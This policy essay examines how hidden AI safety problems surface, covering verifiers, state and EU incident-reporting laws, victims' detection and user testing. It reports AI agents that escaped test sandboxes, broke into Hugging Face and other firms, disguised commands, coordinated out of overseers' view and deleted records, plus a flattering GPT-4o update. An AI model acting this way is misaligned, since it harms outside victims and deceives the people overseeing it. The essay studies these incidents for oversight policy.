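Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, would create a legal basis for independent verification of developers' safety claims. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

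A legal requirement would stop developers from revoking access, but it might still let them choose the verifier. If developers could pick from a list of approved firms and pay them directly, a strict firm might lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a levy on the industry. It could also require verifiers to report serious findings to the government, as auditors must.

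The main objection to a more adversarial relationship is that verifiers would learn less. Embedded evaluators learn a lot because employees speak freely to them and developers volunteer documents. If a verifier's finding could lead to one of the large daily fines in the FRONTIER Act, lawyers would probably want to sit in on interviews, staff might write less down, and the company would have reason to share only what the law required. Paying verifiers for each fault they found would make this worse and tempt them to exaggerate.

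The objection is strongest for problems that a developer's leaders have not noticed and would want to fix. Anthropic's fourth break-in, for example, came to light because the company was cooperating. The objection is much weaker for problems that leaders have decided to hide, since they would not volunteer evidence of those to a friendly evaluator either. The history of auditing also counts somewhat against the objection, because auditors exposed a much larger share of frauds after the 2002 reforms made them less dependent on management.

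Lawmakers could let embedded evaluators keep working by agreement and publishing their views, and give a separate public inspector the power to demand records. The inspector would step in when an evaluator reported that a developer had refused access or redacted something important. METR's statements about withheld evidence, which Anthropic is now free to ignore, would then prompt the inspector to act.

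## Regulators and compulsory incident reports

METR and the other embedded assessors may publish what they find, but no law requires them to. Developers, by contrast, have had to report certain incidents to California since January 2026, and will have to report them to New York and Illinois from January 2027. The European Union has a similar rule. These laws could bring out an incident that every employee and evaluator had kept quiet about, but the state laws cover very few incidents, and the public cannot read the reports.

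A legislature that creates a reporting duty has to decide which events trigger it, how quickly the company must report, what the report must contain, who receives it, what the penalty is for failing to report, and how much the public will see. The trigger matters most, because the deadline and penalty don't apply if the law does not count the event as an incident.

### Three states, one definition

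California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its reporting duty makes no exception for models used only inside the company. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

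The report can be brief. The law requires it to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident but changed other details. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IAPP reported that the original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence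 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | In force | Deadline for an ordinary report | Recipient | Maximum fine | First anonymised summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | From January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | From January 2028 |
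| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | By January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None required |

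The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Their yearly summaries will pool the incidents and leave out company names, so readers might learn that something happened but not whose model was involved. There are so few frontier developers that journalists may sometimes be able to guess which one it was.

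### What counts as a critical safety incident

The shared definition has four categories.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. A foreign spy could copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to report it under this category unless somebody got hurt.
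2. A catastrophic risk comes true. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. An event on this scale would probably be in the news already, so the report would mainly add the fact that an AI model had contributed to it.
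3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, but property damage alone does not count.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators chose this when they amended SB 53 to limit some categories to incidents that result in harm.

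Most of the problems a developer might conceal fall outside all four categories. A dangerous tendency that staff discover by testing for it is not an incident, because the fourth category excludes such tests. Anthropic's accidental training on Claude's chain of thought was a mistake by the company rather than a deception by the model. The Claude break-ins injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic published all of these anyway, but a less open company could probably have kept quiet about them without breaking the reporting rules.

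### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories. The breach would fall into the fourth only if it met all of that category's conditions.

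The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may also just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The essay *The Courtesy Regime* recounts that the agents disguised the commands they used in the attack, but hiding from Hugging Face is not the same as deceiving OpenAI.

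The essay also argues that the category cannot apply because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the relevant controls, but this is only partly right. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, but it had also confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and they broke out of it.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably did happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

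They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and a break-in with no injuries is a long way from mass casualties. One could reasonably reply that the laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that the breach involved both on a much smaller scale. The breach is therefore some evidence that the model, or a successor, could do something worse.

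California officials did not adopt that reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed the stricter bill instead, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

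Arnold and Llerena also object that nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows a higher risk, without the details that a report is supposed to supply. Some of those details emerged only in August, when OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards (Fortune, 2026). The coordination might be relevant to whether the models had evaded OpenAI's monitoring, but a company deciding whether to report may not yet know such details itself.

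Other American disclosure laws did not fill the gap. *The Courtesy Regime* notes that the federal rule on cybersecurity incidents covers only listed companies, and neither firm was listed. Data-breach laws mostly apply to whoever held the stolen personal data, so any duty under them would have fallen on Hugging Face.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, with no billion-dollar minimum. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death or serious harm to one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

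*The Courtesy Regime* concludes that, even so, the Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified, because it harmed nobody's health and did no irreversible damage. The essay acknowledges that this is contestable. It does not consider harm to property or the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. The code asks signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and it mentions cyberattacks and stolen weights.

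The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger in Europe than in California. The duty was still uncertain, because one of the two models was unreleased and the act mainly concerns models on the EU market. The AI Office also could not impose fines until 2 August, after the breach. A report to the office would have been confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made one.

### The enforcement record

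The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerned a developer's safety framework rather than an incident report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards called for by its own safety framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. OpenAI disputed this. Fortune (2026) reported that the group thought OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but it does not appear to have announced an investigation or a fine since.

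Outsiders could make that accusation because the framework and OpenAI's description of the model were both public. They cannot check incident reports the same way. The Office of Emergency Services accepts the reports confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and the number it has received is not public. Its first summary is not due until January 2027. If that summary shows no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, serious events fell outside the definition, or a developer illegally failed to report one.

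### What the federal government learns

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Courtesy Regime* reports that much of the framework was to be classified, and that the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

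Developers may not feel entirely free to decline. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The government may therefore learn a lot about dangerous models, but it has no duty to share it. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

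If officials discovered a hidden model behaviour this way, the public would probably hear of it only through a leak or a visible action such as a forced withdrawal. The review also takes place before release, so a model that a developer keeps for its own use might never go through it.

State laws give officials some information about such models through developers' quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. But SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and its clause on sharing reports with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York's law expressly lets officials share the summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions in some states hard to understand, because the federal government is usually better placed to act on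 a national security risk.

### Wider duties and their costs

Arnold and Llerena want the reporting requirement to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from a report. A developer would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that showed a failure of its safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. They would also extend the rules to cover more events involving unreleased models.

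Arnold and Llerena also think the reports should contain much more. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A "short and plain statement" need not include any of this. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give agencies the power to investigate and to update the rules as the technology changes.

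New York already has some of that flexibility, since its new office can consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot widen the definition of an incident by itself. Under SB 53, another department reviews the law's definitions every year, but only those of frontier models and developers.

Supporters of narrow reporting duties argue, with good reason, that long reports take up the time of people trying to contain an incident and may include trade secrets or details of a weakness that others could exploit. However, a duty that covers only the risks a company has formally assessed gives the company a reason to assess fewer of them.

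Broad reporting duties could also overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. Tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour were under investigation in 2026. If developers reported 30,000 a year and an official spent just one hour on each, the regulator would need about 17 full-time staff to read them.

Reporting rules that left out harmless events would discard most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Near misses like these can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone.

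Arnold and Llerena would reduce the reporting burden by varying the deadline. Companies would give quick notice of the most severe incidents and send a full report after dealing with the emergency. Many other incidents could go into periodic reports, with some combined and anonymised. This seems a better way to avoid flooding regulators with reports than a threshold of 50 casualties.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems support both learning and punishment well, because people who expect a penalty report less. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems, while a separate agency regulates the airlines. NASA's system has received more than two million reports. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so separating reporting from regulation does not guarantee cooperation.

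California's arrangement is a little closer to the aviation model, because the emergency office receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue. In Illinois, each report also goes directly to the attorney general, which may make companies more cautious about what they write.

The breach has increased support for wider duties. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power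 to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, but they have not changed the definition in SB 53.

### Noticing, classifying and fearing discovery

Even a well-written reporting duty works only if the developer notices the event, classifies it honestly, and believes that silence would be risky.

The deadline for reporting an incident does not start while the log that recorded it goes unread. The record of Anthropic's January break-in went unread for about seven months, and neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have started in that time. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents, but set no minimum standard for how they look for them.

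Classification gives companies room to evade reporting rules, and companies in other industries have done so. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, when federal rules on safety defects were vague, denied that defects existed, gave the regulator misleading answers, and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars over the problems it had disputed.

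Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had stolen the encryption key. Research on these laws found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI developer has at least as much room to argue about whether a model was being "deceptive".

The risk of a fine is unlikely to persuade a large company to report an incident. Suppose the state had a one in three chance of discovering an unreported incident, the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud. The expected fine for a first violation would be at most about $333,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest developer that can be fined. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, so the expected fine at the same odds could be €5 million or more.

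Damage to a company's reputation if someone else reveals the incident is probably a stronger deterrent. That threat is real when the incident has a victim outside the company. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test. When all the evidence is inside the company, the main threat of exposure comes from its staff, who can lawfully tell the state that the company has broken its duty to report.

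### Regulators who inspect

An inspector does not have to wait for a company to classify an event correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch the work and read the records. Industry regulators had a similar advantage over the SEC in exposing corporate fraud.

None of the three state laws creates inspectors of this kind. The EU comes closer, because the AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. The office had only about 38 people to enforce these rules in August 2026, according to *The Courtesy Regime*.

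Illinois will require yearly outside audits from January 2028. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers the developer's safety framework and public statements, not the separate duty to report incidents. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, so a thorough auditor could ask to see the incident log. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and state officials have a right only to the redacted version.

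Inspection works much better against widespread misreporting than against a single concealed event. If 1% of a developer's internal incident records described events it should have reported, an inspector who read 200 records at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^200). If only one of 30,000 records described such an event, the chance would fall to 0.7%. The inspector would then need a good automated search or a tip from someone who knew where to look.

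Wei and Heim note that some regulators also avoid soliciting reports that might make their own supervision look poor. And a developer that wanted to hide an incident could leave it out of the log. The inspector would then have to compare the log with other evidence, such as raw transcripts, network records or complaints from an outside victim.

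## Outside companies and people affected by an incident

A developer can leave an incident out of its own log, but it cannot erase the traces on somebody else's computers. When a model breaks into an outside system, as in case 3, the owner of that system has signed no confidentiality agreement and has no job or shares at the developer to lose by speaking. The owner may also need help from the police or have to warn its own customers, and either step tells more people about the incident.

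However, a victim can see only what happened on its own systems. Its records contain commands, stolen passwords and network addresses, which rarely identify who was behind them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents on its platform in July 2026. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but did not know which model had powered them. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses implied that a person had misused a model, but the attack resulted from a test that had gone wrong at OpenAI.

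A victim may also keep quiet because a break-in is embarrassing or because it wants the developer's help. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI, after admitting its role, gave Hugging Face access to a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model with fewer restrictions on hacking, for use in defence. Hugging Face had already gone public, and nothing suggests that OpenAI gave this access in exchange for Hugging Face's discretion. But a developer could compensate a less prominent victim on condition that the victim stay silent.

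### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column shows how many days passed before the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to break into an internal software service at OpenAI | 74 |
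| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity | 56 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 24 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that the software service has suffered a serious break-in, and take it offline | 16 |
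| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 14 |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 10 to 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data | 4 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 2 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible | 1 |
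| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 0 |

The detection lag is 10 days counted from the intrusion, 56 days from when agents first got onto the internet without permission, and 74 days from the first attempted break-in. The 10-day figure is the right one for comparison with ordinary cyberattacks. The longer figures better measure how long a dangerous tendency went unreported while people inside the company had evidence of it.

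The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so stopping the run then might have prevented it. OpenAI staff had looked at the evidence, but the company failed to recognise what it meant. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages that the agents had been leaving for one another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

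Hugging Face noticed the intrusion earlier in the week it issued its notice, roughly 13 to 15 July. That was about four to six days before the alert that made OpenAI investigate. But Hugging Face could not identify the system responsible on its own. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the intrusion only to an unnamed AI agent system.

That day, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two that its attacker had taken. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. On the day of the disclosure, Kahn and Forlini had reported that OpenAI detected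 the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it. According to the later, less flattering account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned of its own role from the reply.

Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI by itself, but it was an unusually capable victim. It uses AI to sort through security warnings, and it used AI to analyse the attack in hours instead of days, although the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. The intrusion was also conspicuous, with about 17,600 recovered actions in less than five days.

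Hugging Face is the only affected party known to have raised the alarm itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI's report describes how its own investigators identified outside parties that the agents had used.

### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted a series of searches. Anthropic began its review two days later, on 23 July, and identified its three break-ins the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In the most serious break-in, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company.

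Irregular tested models for several developers, so the same fault could have affected all of them. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". Anthropic's warning probably prompted these notices, though Irregular may already have started checking after OpenAI's disclosure.

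Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, a day after UK government testers reported their own incident with Claude. Meta's model had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to the statement in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The comparison suggests one reason the admission was easier to make, because the third company to confess can present its case as part of an industry problem instead of facing a scandal alone, as the first does.

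Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in public repositories. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the incidents when Irregular informed it. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. The Wall Street Journal revealed the break-ins in September, and Google confirmed them on 18 September.

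By then Google had told the three companies, and none of them is known to have spoken publicly either. One of them could have been the newspaper's source. If not, all three knew about the break-in, were free to talk and chose not to. That would be unsurprising, since organisations in ACFE's fraud survey told the media about only 1% of the frauds they discovered.

In another case, researchers discovered the incident before the developer or the victim reported it. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they had found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made to a German programming wiki in May and June. Although the wiki was public, nobody detected the edits until late August. *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026), published nine days after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach,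 described the takeover as previously undisclosed and reported that OpenAI was investigating it. Either OpenAI's reviews had missed the wiki or the company had chosen not to mention it.

| Incident | Who raised the alarm | Time until someone noticed | Time from the developer's discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days | 1 day |
| Three Claude break-ins | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 or 4 months | 6 days |
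| Fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Three Gemini break-ins | Irregular, which informed Google | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks, and a newspaper published first |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Outside researchers | 2 to 4 months | The researchers published first |

Nine break-ins at other companies, counting Meta's, came to light between July and September. One of them, the attack on Hugging Face, came to light through the victim's ordinary vigilance. The other eight emerged only after that breach prompted developers and their contractor to look. The collapse of Arthur Andersen similarly exposed frauds that ordinary scrutiny had missed.

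One in nine is well below the one third of frauds that normally come out, but the comparison is rough. Most of the eight were only a few months old when the searches began, so their victims might have noticed them given more time. All eight also happened in tests that Irregular had built, with the same kind of accidental internet connection, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

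The chain also means that exposures come in clusters. If each hidden problem came out independently and at a constant rate, there would not be eight exposures in about eight weeks after none in the previous six months. Similar problems at different developers can stay hidden for a long time and then come out together, but a problem unlike any in the news would not be exposed this way.

### How ordinary victims find out

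Data on ordinary cyberattacks suggest that victims notice attacks more often than the Claude cases imply. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders alerted them in 34%, down from 43%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom.

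A model that breaks into an outside system during a test does not send a ransom note, so this comparison excludes intrusions that the attackers announced. Victims found about 60% of the rest (52 / 86), and outsiders reported about 40%. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, but at that rate two victims would both miss a break-in 16% of the time (0.4²), so this does not prove that intrusions by AI models are harder to detect.

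There are other reasons to expect victims of AI tests to do worse than 60%. Mandiant investigates only intrusions that somebody has already discovered, for clients that can afford to hire it. Intrusions during AI tests can also be brief. Each of the four Claude incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work, after which nothing remained to attract attention. A criminal who encrypts a company's files or a spy who stays for months gives the victim more to find.

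In Mandiant's cases, victims learned of an intrusion a median of 14 days after it began, up from 11 the year before. The median was 25 days when an outsider reported the intrusion, nine when the victim found it, and 122 for espionage. Hugging Face's two to four days was shorter than any of these medians, while the victims of Claude and Gemini went about as long without knowing as espionage victims did.

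Victims may lose their own evidence during such delays. Mandiant warns that many companies keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to reconstruct the longest intrusions. When Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, a break-in from April was between 88 and 117 days old, and the one from January was far older. A company that had already deleted its logs would have to rely on the developer's account of what the model did and could not contradict it.

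### Researchers who break into a developer

Outsiders can also cause the incident themselves by breaking into the developer's systems, as security researchers sometimes do to show that an attacker could. The developer would find such a breach difficult to conceal because the researchers want credit for it. A break-in could in principle also expose case 4 problems. If staff have discussed a skipped safety test or a worrying result in internal messages, an intruder who reads them has both the trace and the proof, and no other outsider can get both without the developer's consent.

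Security breaches are still an unreliable way for concealed safety problems to come to light. Security researchers look for ways in, and they normally stop once they have proved that one exists. Searching the files for hidden safety problems would go well beyond that purpose and probably get them into serious legal trouble. Criminals might read everything, but publishing a developer's safety tests would earn them less than other uses of its secrets.

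### Do these cases show that voluntary disclosure works?

Whatever the law required, OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day of recognising it. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that none of the victims it had reached had noticed, encouraged other developers to search their own records, and later reported a fourth break-in. Both companies let METR examine what had happened. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also described how a model escaped from its test environment and posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions this incident, which did not involve breaking into another company.

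A disclosure is evidence of a company's openness only if the company could realistically have stayed silent, and OpenAI hardly could. Hugging Face, the victim, had published an account of the attack, contacted the FBI and found the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face or the police might have named it.

Anthropic was under much less pressure in July, so its first disclosure is the best evidence for the objection. It could have told the victims privately and said nothing in public. It had to expect that one of them, or Irregular, might talk, and OpenAI's example had made an admission less damaging. But Google faced much the same situation and made the opposite choice.

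These cases are unusually easy to compare because the contractor, the type of fault and the date of discovery were almost identical. Anthropic published within a week and Meta soon afterwards, while Google waited until a newspaper had the story. Three companies are too few to establish a rate, particularly since any developer that received the same warning and kept it secret would not be counted.

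Google could argue that publication would have achieved little. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that the break-ins did no damage, that the model stopped after identifying the companies as real, and that its behaviour was not misalignment. Google had informed those affected and worked with Irregular to change the tests.

That defence has two weaknesses. First, Google did not identify the Gemini model involved, so outsiders cannot check Google's conclusion. In July, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents, but withdrew it six weeks later after examining the transcripts more closely. Second, secrecy keeps other developers from learning that they should look for similar incidents. If Anthropic had dealt with its break-ins as quietly as Google did, Meta's might never have become public.

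Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide which events outsiders examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. But the period they examined began after the June alert and ended before OpenAI's response. Anthropic gave METR a broader remit, with at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

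The June alert also shows how little a victim can reveal about the developer. Hugging Face's evidence could link the attack to OpenAI, but it didn't include the alert that OpenAI's staff had received two weeks earlier. The alert is also missing from the detailed timeline that Willison compiled from OpenAI's conference talk of 5 August. OpenAI disclosed it three weeks later in the technical report, 60 days after the alert and 36 days after first admitting the breach. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since no outside company could have forced it to disclose the alert.

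## Users and independent researchers testing released models

Hugging Face could study OpenAI's agents only through the traces of their attack. But once a model is released, as in case 1, anyone with an account can test it directly, and users have repeatedly noticed strange behaviour within days. They are much less likely to find a tendency that appears rarely or only in special circumstances, and a developer could most easily hide that kind of tendency.

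### What answers and weights reveal

A person who can only send text to a model and read its answers can often prove that a behaviour exists, because other people can try the same prompt. This does not show what caused the behaviour, how many other users have encountered it, or whether the developer already knew. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists evidence that companies keep to themselves, including users' conversations, incident reports, the data used to adjust models and internal test results. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can change it overnight, log what a tester tries, and close the tester's account.

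Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets people run the model on their own machines. Researchers can test it as often as their hardware allows, compare it with an earlier version, and train it further to see whether it has abilities it didn't show in earlier tests. They can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The developer cannot alter or withdraw a downloaded copy. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their most capable models, so outsiders usually have to judge those models by their answers.

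### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in a share p of all conversations. The chance that n randomly chosen conversations all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester therefore needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

At a rate of one in a million, that is about three million conversations. Reading one a minute for 40 hours a week would take a person about 25 years.

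Together, users reach that number very quickly. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Assuming, for illustration, that an average conversation contains five messages, they had 500 million conversations a day.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Times users meet it per day |
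|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 300 | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | One every two days |

The figures in the last column are probably too low by now. ChatGPT grew from just over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

The 500 people who encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour on a given day do not know about one another. Each sees a single odd answer that looks like an ordinary mistake, and asking again usually produces a normal one. Only the developer could search all the conversations and see the pattern.

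A well-funded group can afford to run three million automated tests, but somebody still has to recognise the bad answers. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, the tester would get about 300 false alarms along with about three real cases.

By the same formula, if n tests produce no bad answers, the behaviour could still occur at a rate of up to about 3 / n. After a thousand clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1.5 million conversations a day at ChatGPT's scale.

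In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more queries. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But a tester has to choose the behaviour in advance, so the method is of little use for finding a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of.

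This assumes that the tests resemble real use. Some behaviours depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase, task or type of user. A model might misbehave every time the trigger is present and never otherwise. Three million tests would then miss the behaviour if none of them included the trigger, even though a single test that did would reveal it.

### Four discoveries

OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. By 27 April OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

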